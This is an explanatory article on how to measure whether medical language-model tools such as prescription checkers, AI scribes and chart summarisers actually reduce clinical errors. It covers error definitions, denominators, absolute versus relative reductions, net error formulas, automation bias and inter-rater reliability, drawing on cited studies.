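# Measuring whether a medical language model reduces clinical errors, and what early studies can claim

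## Medical errors, language-model tools and the missing benchmark

A medical error is a wrong action, or a failure to act, in diagnosis, treatment or record-keeping, whether or not the patient is harmed. WHO's *Patient safety* (2023) puts diagnostic errors at 5–20% of encounters between doctors and patients, and estimates that health care harms around one patient in ten, with more than half of that harm preventable. In the past few years, hospitals, researchers and software companies have tried to lower these rates with large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text and produce new text. Many report that their tools reduce errors, but this is hard to check because most of the available tests evaluate the software rather than its effect on patient care.

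### Errors, adverse events and near misses

AHRQ PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, separates errors of commission (doing something wrong) from errors of omission (failing to do the right thing). The older definition in National Academies Press' *Glossary and Acronyms* describes an error as either a sound plan carried out wrongly or a wrong plan. Record-keeping belongs in the definition because several of the new tools write or summarize records, and a false statement in a record can mislead the next clinician who reads it.

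An adverse event is harm to a patient caused by care rather than by the illness. A near miss is an error that did not harm the patient, either because someone caught it or by luck.

Errors and adverse events do not always occur together, as penicillin prescribing shows. A doctor who prescribes penicillin to a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy makes an error as soon as the order is written. The error is a near miss if the pharmacist stops the order, or if the patient takes the tablets and has no reaction. The second example comes from NPSF (2010), a glossary from the National Patient Safety Foundation. If a patient with no known allergy receives penicillin for an infection that calls for it and reacts badly, the patient has suffered an adverse event, but nobody made an error. A tool that compares prescriptions with allergy records could prevent the first case but not the second.

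Health.mil's *Patient Safety Event (PS Event)* (2023), from the US military health system, limits "near miss" to events that never reach the patient and uses "no-harm event" for those that reach the patient without causing harm, so the swallowed penicillin would be a no-harm event. AHRQ's broader definition of "near miss" suits the evaluation of software better, because overlooking the allergy is the same failure whether or not the patient reacts.

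Errors also far outnumber injuries. Jennane, Madani and colleagues (2011), in *Incidence of medication errors in a Moroccan medical intensive care unit*, followed a 12-bed unit in Rabat for six weeks. They found 492 errors in 4,942 medication orders, and nearly three-quarters of the errors involved the route of administration. Among all the errors, 113 could have injured a patient but did not, and eight did.

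### Four kinds of tool

Clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians advice or warnings about a particular patient, is older than language models. Hospitals have long used programs that check new prescriptions against the patient's allergy list. Their record is a reason for caution about newer tools, because Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018) found in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* that clinicians override up to 90% of the alerts.

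Prescription checkers built on language models are meant to do more than match two lists. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested one such system at a Chinese teaching hospital. The software looks up the package insert for each drug and adds the relevant passages to the model's instructions. The model returns a suspected problem, the evidence for it and a recommended action, and a pharmacist decides. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studied a medication checker across 16 specialties in Singapore.

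A clinician using a diagnostic adviser describes a patient and asks what is wrong and what to do. Some advisers are general chatbots, and others search medical literature before they answer. They are already in ordinary use. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 66% for the share of American physicians who use language models.

AI scribes record the conversation in the consulting room and draft the clinic note. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), doctors at the University of California, Davis rated 356 such drafts in 2024. They found something missing in 18% and something invented in 11.5%.

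Record summarisers condense a long chart into a paragraph or two. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) collected comments from ten doctors on 147 summaries. Of these comments, 46 concerned missing information and only five concerned false information. One of the five concerned a serious error, in which a summary described aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as moderate when the cardiology note recorded it as severe. The model dated from March 2023, so the rates are out of date. Later software has also tended to omit information. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs from a Dutch hospital in April 2025 and found the model's versions less complete than the doctors' and about equally correct.

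These tools reduce errors in different ways. Checkers and advisers are supposed to catch somebody else's mistakes. Note writers and summarisers produce the text themselves, so they reduce errors only if their text, after a clinician has corrected it, contains fewer mistakes than the clinician would have made writing it.

### From an error to a harm avoided

The claim that a checker or an adviser makes care safer depends on a sequence of events. An error is present, the tool flags it, the clinician sees the flag and acts correctly, and the patient avoids harm that would otherwise have occurred.

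Coiera (2019), in *Assessing Technology Success and Failure Using Information Value Chain Theory*, describes a general version of this chain for health software and warns against assuming that a good result at one step carries over to the next. His worked example is a program that reported quality indicators to cardiac rehabilitation teams. Out of 1,000 indicators, the teams learned of a problem from 614. They chose 379 of those for action and acted on 31, but no outcomes changed. Coiera attributes this to the clinics, which could not turn decisions into changes in care, and concludes that a better program would have made no difference.

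When errors are rare enough, most of even a good tool's flags will be false alarms. Experts judged 29% of the prescriptions in Liu and colleagues' sample inappropriate, and at that rate about 80% of the tool's flags would be right. The researchers calculate that this figure would fall to about 53% if 10% of prescriptions were inappropriate, and to 35% if 5% were. Their sample also contained no clinically significant drug interactions, so the study did not test whether the tool can catch them.

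A tool can also miss an error, often because it lacks the necessary information. Liu and colleagues' checker had no access to allergies, earlier medication or kidney function. Even when software does read the allergy field, the field may be incomplete. Légat and colleagues describe a hospital where staff had only partly completed 114 of 117 allergy boxes. Tools that give advice mostly fail by omission, which accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues counted.

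Clinicians also have to look at a tool's output for it to help. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 physicians wrote management plans, and some of those with access to a chatbot never opened it. Older alert systems, by contrast, interrupt so often that clinicians stop reading the alerts, a problem known as alert fatigue. Légat and colleagues report one study in which clinicians overrode 81% of 158,023 drug-allergy alerts. Many of those overrides may well have been right (a common reason was that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble), but clinicians who override alerts out of habit dismiss the important ones along with the useless ones.

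A clinician who sees a flag can still accept a wrong one or dismiss a correct one. Liu and colleagues' checker flagged 77 prescriptions, and the pharmacists accepted 66 of the flags and overrode 11. One of the overrides dismissed a real problem, and five of the accepted flags were on prescriptions that the experts considered fine. In live care, each of those five could have become an introduced error, one that enters care because a clinician followed the tool's wrong advice. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, makes such errors more likely. Clinicians also fail to use good advice. In Wu and colleagues' study, physicians often left sound suggestions from the chatbot out of their final plans.

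The last thing to measure is the harm itself. Most errors would have hurt no one, and another person might have caught some of the rest. Liu and colleagues worked on stored prescriptions and had no contact with patients, so their study did not measure harm, and most studies of these tools don't either.

In a hypothetical example, if a tool flags 90% of 1,000 errors, clinicians read 80% of the flags, and they respond correctly to 70% of those they read, only 504 errors are corrected. If the errors are about as dangerous as those in the Rabat unit, where eight in 492 injured someone, correcting 504 would prevent about eight injuries, before subtracting any caused by introduced errors. A developer could truthfully say the tool detects 90% of errors, halves errors, or prevents about eight injuries per thousand errors.

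The developer's choice of problem partly determines where the chain breaks. *Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support* applies Coiera's chain to intensive care. It argues that a problem too complex for the software breaks the chain early, when the software has to turn data into information, and that the chain breaks late when a correct decision changes nothing because clinicians can do little about the problem.

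### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with an agreed answer key and scoring rule. The simplest kind works like a school exam. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) tested five models on 100 prescriptions from the question bank of a Chinese pharmacists' competition and marked their answers against the official ones.

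Larger benchmarks grade free-text advice. *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,069 open questions that 32 specialists developed and revised. The researchers score the answers on 30 criteria, weighted by how dangerous a mistake would be. Wu and colleagues started from 100 real requests by primary care doctors for a specialist's advice. They listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in those cases and had physicians rate each one from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action that scores 7 or more counts as an error of omission, and recommending one that scores 3 or less counts as an error of commission.

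Such tests are good for comparing models. Every model faces the same cases, and the researchers can run the whole set again when a new one comes out. But they grade answers to fixed questions. Error reduction is a difference between two states of care:

errors per 100 patients without the tool − errors per 100 patients with the tool

A benchmark score doesn't measure how many errors a checker prevents in a clinic or how many it causes. A checker that finds 18 of the 20 errors in a test set scores 90%. It would catch one additional error in a clinic whose pharmacist already catches 17 of those 18, but might catch all 18 in a clinic with no pharmacist. The score is the same for both clinics, and it leaves out the false alarms that staff wrongly act on.

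In Liu and colleagues' study, the model alone flagged all 62 faulty prescriptions. To measure how much it helped, the researchers also had to compare how many the pharmacists caught without it (34) and with it (61). Both pharmacists had only one or two years' experience. Senior staff would probably have caught more unaided, so the same perfect score would have led to a smaller gain.

The comparator, the care a tool is measured against, therefore matters as much as the tool. Wu and colleagues include an imaginary doctor who does nothing. This inaction could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any model they tested, which shows that withholding advice can also harm patients. But patients already get some care, so beating this comparator doesn't establish that a tool improves on it.

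### When nobody has written the answer key

Wu and colleagues needed 29 physicians and 12,747 ratings to build their key. A hospital trying out a new tool rarely has those resources, and published benchmarks seldom fit its task, such as checking prescriptions against the hospital's own drug list or drafting notes in one clinic's format. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization*, which covers summaries of what matters to patients in their own lives, reports a lack of dedicated datasets, annotation standards and evaluation tools for that task.

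Developers therefore make their own benchmarks. Liu and colleagues had two supervising pharmacists judge all 213 prescriptions independently, with a deputy chief pharmacist to settle disagreements. This was their reference standard, the procedure a study uses to decide whether an error was present. It was careful but still missed some errors. The panel found three more faulty prescriptions when it rechecked those that the reviews had flagged but the panel had originally passed.

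Taylor and colleagues wrote a short questionnaire for evaluating their note-writing tool. Doctors used it to mark whether a draft wrongly included something from the visit, omitted something, invented something or showed bias, and to rate how dangerous each fault would be on a scale from 0 to 5. They took a median of 38 seconds to complete it, which is why the team could collect 356 ratings. But each doctor judged drafts of their own consultations by their own sense of danger, and the team did not set out to validate the scale rigorously. A second hospital could therefore use the same form and get a different error rate for equally good notes.

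### Why run early studies at all

Most of the evidence on these tools comes from early work. A proof of concept is an early study meant to show that a tool can do its task, not that it improves care. Coiera similarly distinguishes whether a system does what it is meant to do from whether it is the best choice for a real-world problem. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* is a typical proof of concept that examines whether a note writer can be adapted to ward rounds in which several professions speak. In another, *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe working from video got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong in simulated medication histories.

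A preliminary analysis reports results before the planned data, checks or comparisons are complete, however ambitious the study is. A large trial that could eventually show better care yields only a preliminary analysis if the researchers publish halfway through. A small proof of concept isn't preliminary if it is finished.

Early studies are cheap and can find faults before they harm patients. Taylor and colleagues ran their pilot before their health system deployed the scribe widely. They found that 19 of the 356 drafts contained a mistake that could have caused serious harm if uncorrected, and that doctors had left 15% of the 960 notes with editing data unchanged. Kahl and colleagues found in a test environment that their summariser could take in so little text that one doctor got a summary of only two notes. Researchers can also use the rough error rate from a pilot to calculate how large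 a proper comparison has to be.

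## Stating what "fewer errors" means

Nobody can test the claim that a tool "reduces errors" until its developer has specified which errors, of what severity, per what unit, in which patients, compared with what care and over what period. Each choice can change the headline figure, and some can reverse it. *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with older software that has no language model. The study followed an Australian children's hospital whose wards moved in random order from paper medication charts to electronic prescribing. The researchers reviewed 35,260 orders from before the change, the first 70 days after it and a year later.

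### Which errors, and how serious

In the first 70 days, the rate of clinical errors, such as a wrong dose or drug, did not change significantly. Procedural errors, which concern how a doctor writes an order rather than the treatment itself, fell by 35%. Clinical errors that could have caused harm needing treatment, or worse, rose by 62%.

The hospital could truthfully have announced any of these results, or a combined one. Paper charts had 114 procedural errors and 14.5 clinical errors per 100 orders, so a combined rate mostly reflects procedural errors. That rate fell by about a third, even though prescribing became more dangerous over the same period.

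It also matters which errors a study excludes, and people who repeat its result tend not to mention the exclusions. *Providers benchmark to reduce medication errors*, an item in a trade newsletter, reported that a Boston hospital had cut its medication error rate by 81% with computerised ordering. The study behind that figure, by David Bates, did not count missed doses.

Even a fair average can combine increases in some types of error with decreases in others. A year after the switch, wrong-route errors at the children's hospital were down 56% and duplicate prescriptions were up 48%. Ong and colleagues found a similar split with their language-model checker. Pharmacists using it found 66% of the errors that could have caused serious harm, about 1.5 times their rate without it, but they did worse on wrong doses with the tool (43%) than without it (52%).

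Counting every error gives a study plenty of events, but most are minor. Only 27% of the clinical errors at the children's hospital had the potential to cause harm that needed treatment. Counting only serious errors is closer to what patients care about, but those errors are rare. *Investigating the prevalence and causes of prescribing errors in general practice* (Avery, 2012) found an error in about one in 20 prescribed items and a severe error in one in 550. Studies should report both counts and fix the definition of "serious" before anyone sees the results.

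Either count is still a surrogate outcome, a measure that stands in for the outcome patients care about. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested AI Consult, a language-model tool that checks clinicians' decisions, in Kenyan clinics. Treatment plans were rated better with the tool, but the rate of treatment failure did not change significantly.

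### Errors per what

The 492 errors that Jennane and colleagues found in Rabat come to 10 per 100 orders, 780 per 100 admissions or 967 per 1,000 patient-days. In *Prevalence and Causes of Prescribing Errors*, a study of British hospitals, 7.5% of prescribed items contained an error, but so did 36% of patients' charts, because each chart lists many items. All of these figures are valid, but they can't be compared with each other, and published studies mix them. *Prevalence, contributing factors, and interventions to reduce medication errors* found outpatient prescribing error rates from 0 to 91% of medicines, and one study that counted 2,073 errors without a denominator.

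The natural unit for counting errors of omission is the opportunity for error, which *Care homes' use of medicines study* defines as an act that can be erroneous. Its researchers found 32 failures to monitor a drug properly among 218 prescribed items that required monitoring, a rate of 14.7%. Divided by all the medicines in the study (roughly 1,840, judging by its other figures), the same 32 failures would give a rate of less than 2%.

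A denominator can also mislead when the tool itself changes it. Westbrook and colleagues divided the errors that had actually harmed a child by four different totals:

| Errors that harmed a patient | Paper charts | First 70 days of software | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| per 1,000 orders | 1.45 | 1.55 | +7% |
| per 1,000 errors | 10.01 | 8.84 | −12% |
| per 1,000 patient-days | 2.66 | 3.10 | +17% |
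| per 100 admissions | 0.79 | 1.13 | +43% |

There were only 14 such errors on paper and 26 with the software, so chance could explain all four changes. But the changes differ from one another because each rate divides the same errors by a different total. Doctors wrote about 5.4 orders per admission on paper and 7.3 with the software, perhaps partly because the patients differed, and the extra orders lowered the rate per order. The rate per 1,000 errors is the worst of the four for judging safety, because an increase in harmless errors makes it look better.

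A model that prompts clinicians to order more tests or drugs could lower the number of errors per order without reducing the number of errors each patient experiences. Errors per visit or per patient is the safer measure for such a tool.

Counting visits has its own cost. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, an earlier study of AI Consult, had physicians give the treatment in each visit a single rating, and a low rating counted as one error. A visit with three wrong drugs therefore counted the same as a visit with one. (How such raters decide what is an error is a problem of its own.)

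### In which patients

The patients in a study largely determine the starting error rate, and the starting rate determines what a percentage reduction is worth. Call the error rate under the comparator C and the rate with the tool T. Then:

relative risk reduction = (C − T) / C

absolute risk reduction = C − T

number needed to treat = 1 / (C − T)

The number needed to treat is the number of patients who must receive a treatment to prevent one bad event. For a prescription checker, it is the number of prescriptions the tool must check to prevent one error.

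Root and Smeeth (2017), in *NNTs and NNHs*, use statins to illustrate the difference between relative and absolute risk reduction. Statins cut the risk of heart attacks and similar events by about 20%, whether a person's starting risk is high or low. For someone with a 1% risk over ten years, that lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points, so 500 people must take the drug for one to benefit. For someone with a 20% risk, it lowers the risk by 4 points, so 25 people must take the drug for one to benefit.

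Error rates vary even more widely than that. In *The impact of a prescription review and prescriber feedback system*, a trial in primary care clinics, pharmacists found errors in 48% of prescriptions at the outset. Suppose an invented tool cuts errors by 25% wherever anyone installs it. Its value in those clinics and in Avery's English practices would be:

| Starting error rate | Rate with the tool | Absolute reduction | Number to check per error avoided |
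| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48% of prescriptions | 36% | 12 points | about 8 |
| 5% of items | 3.75% | 1.25 points | 80 |
| 0.18% of items (severe errors only) | 0.14% | 0.045 points | 2,200 |

Relative and absolute figures can rank two results differently. Korom and colleagues report that AI Consult cut diagnostic errors by 16.0% and treatment errors by 12.7%, so the relative reduction was larger for diagnosis. The absolute reduction was larger for treatment, where the number needed to treat was 13.9 visits, compared with 18.1 for diagnosis. These figures imply that treatment errors were more common without the tool, occurring in about 57% of visits, compared with about 35% for diagnostic errors.

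A single result can also produce several percentages. Pharmacists in Ong and colleagues' study found 46% of the planted errors alone and 61% with the tool. The researchers describe this as a 32.6% increase in accuracy. It is also a gain of 15 percentage points, or a 28% fall in the errors missed. (The differences between the pharmacists, the tool and the two together were not statistically significant.)

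*Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline, recommends giving both relative and absolute figures, because a relative figure alone can exaggerate an effect on a rare outcome. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites reviews in which only 8–20% of trials gave both.

Researchers often choose patients who are more likely than most to have something wrong, which makes sense when they want to test how a tool handles problems. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, drew 100 of their 300 patients from those whose records met a known indicator of risky prescribing. Only about 4% of the population they sampled from met one. An error rate from such a mixture is a poor guide to the rate in an ordinary surgery, so the team drew another group to estimate performance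 in the wider population.

A developer can also restrict the analysis to certain visits after the fact. Treatment errors fell by 12.7% overall, but by 18.0% in visits where AI Consult raised its most serious treatment alert, or would have raised it if the clinician had had access. Both figures are legitimate, but the larger one applies to fewer visits.

### Compared with what

Most developers of these tools compare them with unaided clinicians. Korom and colleagues compared 57 clinicians who had AI Consult with 49 in the same clinics who did not. A study should still describe what "unaided" means in its clinics. Penda Health, which runs these clinics, had introduced decision-tree reminders for common conditions several years earlier. Along with other quality work, the reminders had raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. A clinic without that history might have more errors for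 a tool to remove, or staff less ready to use one.

Hospitals that already run rule-based alerts need to know what a language model would add. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) compared a language-model system with rule-based software. The rule-based software caught none of the risks specific to groups such as frail older people or patients with poor kidney function, while the language-model system caught most of them. The paper attributes this to such facts usually being in free-text notes and laboratory reports, which the rule-based software cannot read. So the gap depends on the hospital's records as well as on the software, and would probably be smaller at a hospital that already feeds kidney results into its rules.

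Ong and colleagues present their checker as an alternative to rule-based alerts but did not test it against any, partly because the alerts differ so much between hospitals. That is a fair reason to omit the comparison, but without it a hospital can't use their result to decide whether to replace its current software. A proper comparison would measure the rule-based software as clinicians use it. They override most of its alerts, so counting the correct ones would overstate how many errors it prevents.

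A pharmacist's check is a harder baseline for a model to improve on. *A new approach on assessing clinical pharmacists' impact on prescribing errors* reports that, in a surgical intensive care unit, errors affected 14.12% of monitored medicines before clinical pharmacists joined the team, then 5.13% and 3.25% in two later phases with them.

### Over what period

Clinical errors at the children's hospital were slow to fall. A year after the change, they were 36% lower than under paper prescribing, but potentially harmful errors had only returned to about their original level. Westbrook and colleagues point to earlier studies of children's prescribing with a similar pattern, in which there was no reduction at six or nine months but a significant one at around 15 months.

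AI Consult's figures also depend on the period measured. Treatment errors fell by 4.3% in the first month, a change that could have been chance, and by 12.7% in the next seven weeks, when managers coached clinicians to act on the alerts. The later figure better indicates how the tool performs in routine use, but only for clinics that provide the coaching. A study lasting a few weeks cannot show whether clinicians will still read the alerts two years later.

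### Net error reduction

A tool that gives advice can cause errors as well as prevent them, so a count of the errors it prevents should subtract the ones it causes. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* applies the same idea to drug trials, using "net" relative risk reduction to mean the benefit of a treatment minus the harm it does.

Take N cases, of which a share e would contain an error without the tool. That makes Ne errors. The tool correctly flags a share s of them, and clinicians act properly on a share a of the correct flags, which removes Nesa errors and leaves Ne(1 − sa). Meanwhile the tool gives harmful advice in a share h of all cases, and clinicians adopt a share b of that advice, which introduces Nhb new errors. Together:

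errors with the tool = N[e(1 − sa) + hb]

net error reduction = N(esa − hb)

Suppose a clinic writes 1,000 prescriptions, 8% of which would contain an error. The tool flags 70% of the errors, and clinicians act on half of those flags. It also gives harmful advice on 4% of prescriptions, and clinicians follow 40% of that advice.

Without the tool, there are 80 errors in 1,000 prescriptions. The tool flags 56 of them and clinicians correct 28, leaving 52. It also gives 40 pieces of harmful advice, and clinicians adopt 16, which brings the total to 68 errors, a net reduction of 12. The developer can truthfully say that the tool "detects 70% of errors", but errors have fallen by 15%. In absolute terms, that is 1.2 percentage points, or one error avoided for every 83 prescriptions.

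These shares are easy to overestimate or leave out. Only a flag that identifies the right problem should count towards s. The model that Normand and colleagues tested flagged every patient who had a medication problem, but it got all the issues and the remedy right for only 46.9% of patients. Override rates for older alerts show that a is often far below one in real clinics. For b, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, which studied an earlier deployment of AI Consult, found 67 of 115 harmful recommendations in clinicians' final notes, so 40% is not an extreme guess.

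Dividing the net reduction by the starting number of errors gives a relative reduction of sa − hb/e. The term sa stays the same from clinic to clinic, but hb/e grows as e shrinks, because the amount of bad advice doesn't depend on how many errors there are to catch. With the shares in the example, the tool adds more errors than it removes when the starting error rate is below about 4.6%.

The comparator matters most here. If the invented tool were introduced in the surgical unit before the pharmacists, when the error rate was 14.12%, it would cut errors by about 24%. From a starting rate of 5.13%, it would cut them by about 4%, and from 3.25%, it would increase them by 14%. Even that is generous to the tool, since it assumes the tool finds the same share of the errors pharmacists miss as of errors overall, and the missed ones are probably harder to find.

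This arithmetic assumes that each case has at most one original error, that acting on a correct flag always fixes it, and that each piece of harmful advice a clinician adopts creates exactly one new error. It also counts every error equally, so if the 16 new errors were more dangerous than the 28 old ones, the clinic could have fewer errors but more injuries. Repeating the calculation for serious errors alone would partly address this.

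The assumption most likely to fail is that clinicians check unflagged cases as carefully as they did before. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested it with 120 senior medical students, who each prescribed for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Every case contained one error. The students missed it 49.1% of the time with no alerts and 8.3% of the time with correct alerts. They did worse than with no alerts when the system was running but failed to flag the error, missing it 77.8% of the time. When the system wrongly warned against a safe drug, they left it out 64.3% of the time, compared with 7.4% with no alerts.

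In the invented clinic, the tool never flags 24 of the 80 errors. If clinicians relaxed as much as those students did, the 24 would grow to 38, and the total would be 82 instead of 68, slightly worse than the 80 without the tool. Practising clinicians may be more careful than students in a simulation, and the experiment paired every missed error with a false alert, so this is closer to a stress test than a forecast. It still shows why researchers should not report a net reduction as a finding if they only calculated it from the tool's accuracy. The formula is useful for planning a study and spotting missing numbers, but measuring the reduction requires counting all the errors with and without the tool.

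### A complete claim

Westbrook and colleagues' later result fits in a sentence: among inpatients at one children's hospital, a year after the change, doctors using electronic prescribing made 11.7 clinical errors of any severity per 100 orders, against 14.5 with paper charts, a reduction of 2.8 per 100 orders, or 19% (36% after adjustment for patients' ages and for differences between wards and patients). With blanks in place of the particulars, and room for the method of judging errors and the statistical uncertainty, the same sentence will serve for any tool:

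> Among [patients and setting], over [period], clinicians using [tool and version] made [T] [type and severity of error] per 100 [unit], including errors the tool introduced, compared with [C] per 100 [unit] with [comparator], as judged by [reference standard]. This is a net reduction of [C − T] per 100 [unit], or [relative reduction]%, with a 95% confidence interval of [range].

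## Deciding what counts as an error when there is no answer key

The hardest part of measuring errors is setting the reference standard. A clinic that sees new patients every day has no answer key, so someone has to review each visit and decide whether the clinician made an error. Competent reviewers often disagree, and their method of deciding can hide a real improvement or make one appear where there is none.

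### Where to look for errors

Incident reports are the easiest source to collect, because staff already write them, but they miss most of what goes wrong. When researchers compared methods on 795 patient records from three hospitals, a systematic search found 204 cases of temporary harm that needed treatment, while the hospitals' voluntary reports contained none. Reports also rise when managers encourage reporting, so a hospital that launches a tool alongside a safety campaign could see reported errors increase even as care improves.

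That comparison used the Global Trigger Tool for its systematic search. A reviewer scans the record for clues, such as an order to stop a drug or an abnormal laboratory result, and a physician then decides whether care harmed the patient and how badly. *A new, evidence-based estimate of patient harms associated with hospital care* (2013) drew on four studies that mainly used this method. The method suits the study of adverse events, but it misses errors that hurt no one and wrong diagnoses that leave no clue in the record. In a unit like the one in Rabat, where very few medication errors injured anyone, reviewers using a trigger tool would miss nearly all the errors that a prescription checker is meant to catch.

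Direct observation catches errors that nobody writes down. An observer might watch a nurse give drugs and compare each dose with the order. This takes a lot of staff time, and people may be more careful while someone is watching. Observers can also see a wrong dose much more easily than a wrong diagnosis.

Some hospitals count the prescriptions that pharmacists stop or change. This count leaves out errors the pharmacists miss, and it depends on how many pharmacists are on duty and how carefully they check. It is a particularly poor measure for a tool that checks prescriptions, because the count will fall if the tool removes errors before pharmacists see them, but also if pharmacists trust the tool and stop checking.

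Expert review of records covers the widest range of errors, including omissions and wrong diagnoses, and many studies of language-model tools use it. Reviewers see only what somebody recorded, though, and the result depends on their opinions. (Researchers can avoid the second problem with seeded errors, which they write into test records themselves, but those say little about how often real errors occur.)

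### How much reviewers disagree

The best evidence on disagreement among reviewers comes from research on hospital deaths, in which doctors read a dead patient's record and judge whether better care would have prevented the death. Hayward and Hofer (2001) had 13 physicians make 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven American veterans' hospitals, and concluded that preventability is "in the eye of the reviewer".

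In *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016) reanalysed those reviews along with 22 doctors' reviews of 191 deaths in England and Wales. They calculated that real differences between cases accounted for 23% of the variation in ratings in the American data and 27% in the British data. The rest came from some reviewers being harsher than others and from unpredictable individual judgements.

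Averaging several independent reviews of the same case reduces the noise. If one review has reliability r, the average of k reviews has:

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If a single review has a reliability (r) of 0.25, averaging two reviews raises it to 0.4 and averaging three raises it to 0.5. It takes 12 reviews to reach 0.8, the level that Manaseki-Holland and colleagues use for deciding whether a particular death was preventable.

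Noise also inflates the count of rare events. In 8.6% of the American reviews, the physician called the death probably or definitely preventable. After the researchers statistically adjusted for inconsistency between reviewers, the share of deaths in those categories fell below 1%. When few deaths are preventable, reviewers have many more chances to wrongly call a death preventable than to miss a preventable one. Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) estimated that a majority vote of three reviewers can overstate the rate of preventable deaths by 50–100%, compared with a panel of 50. They warn of the same problem for any outcome with a true rate below 20%, a range that includes many of the prescribing error rates in the previous section.

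Critics of Hayward and Hofer's study objected in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001) that elderly veterans at seven hospitals could not represent the nation, and that only 62 of the 111 deaths had more than one review. Both are good reasons not to extrapolate a national death toll from the study. But they do little to justify relying on a single review, because every death in the British data had at least two reviews and the reliability was nearly the same.

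According to *How many deaths are due to medical error?*, the studies behind a famous estimate of 98,000 American deaths a year from medical error never formally assessed whether judgements about preventability were reliable. Published estimates of the share of hospital deaths that are potentially preventable range from 6% to 27%, as Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017) note in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*.

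Judging whether a death was preventable is harder than judging a prescription, because the reviewer has to imagine what would have happened with better care. Whether a dose exceeds the recommended maximum is closer to a matter of fact. Reviewers of medical errors should therefore agree more often than reviewers of deaths, but researchers still have to measure agreement in each study.

### Kappa

The usual measure is kappa. Suppose two doctors each read the same 100 visit notes and mark whether the clinician made an error:

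| | Doctor B: error | Doctor B: no error | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor A: error | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Doctor A: no error | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 80 notes. But two doctors who each marked 20 notes at random would agree on 68 on average (4 errors and 64 non-errors). Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

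At least one of the two doctors saw an error in 30 notes, but both saw one in only 10. These counts describe the doctors' judgments better than "80% agreement" does.

Kappa depends on how common errors are, so it is hard to compare between studies. If each doctor had marked half the notes and they still agreed on 80%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6. In *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance* (Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), raters checked a chatbot's advice to simulated patients. So much of the advice was correct that the team switched to a related statistic, Gwet's AC1, which depends less on how common errors are. Publishing the two-by-two table lets readers calculate whichever measure they prefer.

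Raters can agree closely and still be wrong, since people who trained together can share a mistake. Another rater may also produce a different error rate. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the author and one clinician judged whether 50 model answers handled uncertainty properly. They agreed closely (kappa 0.88), approving 54% and 52% of the answers, but a second clinician approved 70%. A study that recruited only the second clinician would have reported far fewer faults in the same answers.

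### A procedure for reviewing cases

Researchers can stop disagreement from favouring the tool, even though they can't remove it. The first step is to write down what counts as an error before anyone sees results, in terms a rater can apply to a particular case. Kaumenova and colleagues counted a wrong answer as harmful if following it could plausibly leave the bowel badly prepared, break the rules on medication or fasting, or lead to a cancelled procedure. They piloted their guidelines and then revised them.

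Raters also need worked examples, especially of borderline cases. The British reviewers in Manaseki-Holland and colleagues' study had a full day and a half-day of training, with practice reviews at home in between. The trainers wanted any remaining disagreements to come from differences of opinion rather than from misreading the form or overlooking a page of the record.

The raters should know the setting where the care was given. A specialist from a teaching hospital may mark the lack of a scan as an error in a clinic that has no scanner, or fail to notice that a drug is unsuitable under local guidelines.

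Raters should not know whether the clinician had the tool or how the patient fared. Doctors judge care more harshly when they know it ended badly, a tendency called hindsight bias. A case commentary from AHRQ PSNet recommends hiding the outcome from anyone who classifies diagnostic mistakes. Hiding whether the clinician had the tool is harder, because the tool's phrasing may show up in the notes. Researchers can ask raters to guess which group each case came from and report how often they were right. They should also assign cases to raters at random, so that the harshest rater doesn't review cases mostly from one group.

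Two raters should judge each case independently, and a more senior clinician should settle disagreements. Having the two raters discuss the case first may not help much, since earlier work cited by Manaseki-Holland and colleagues found that discussion between reviewers did not make peer review more reliable.

Any rechecking should treat flagged and unflagged cases alike. A recheck of flagged cases alone, like the one in Liu and colleagues' study, can reclassify a tool's false alarm as a correct flag, but it can't reveal an error that neither the tool nor the pharmacists noticed.

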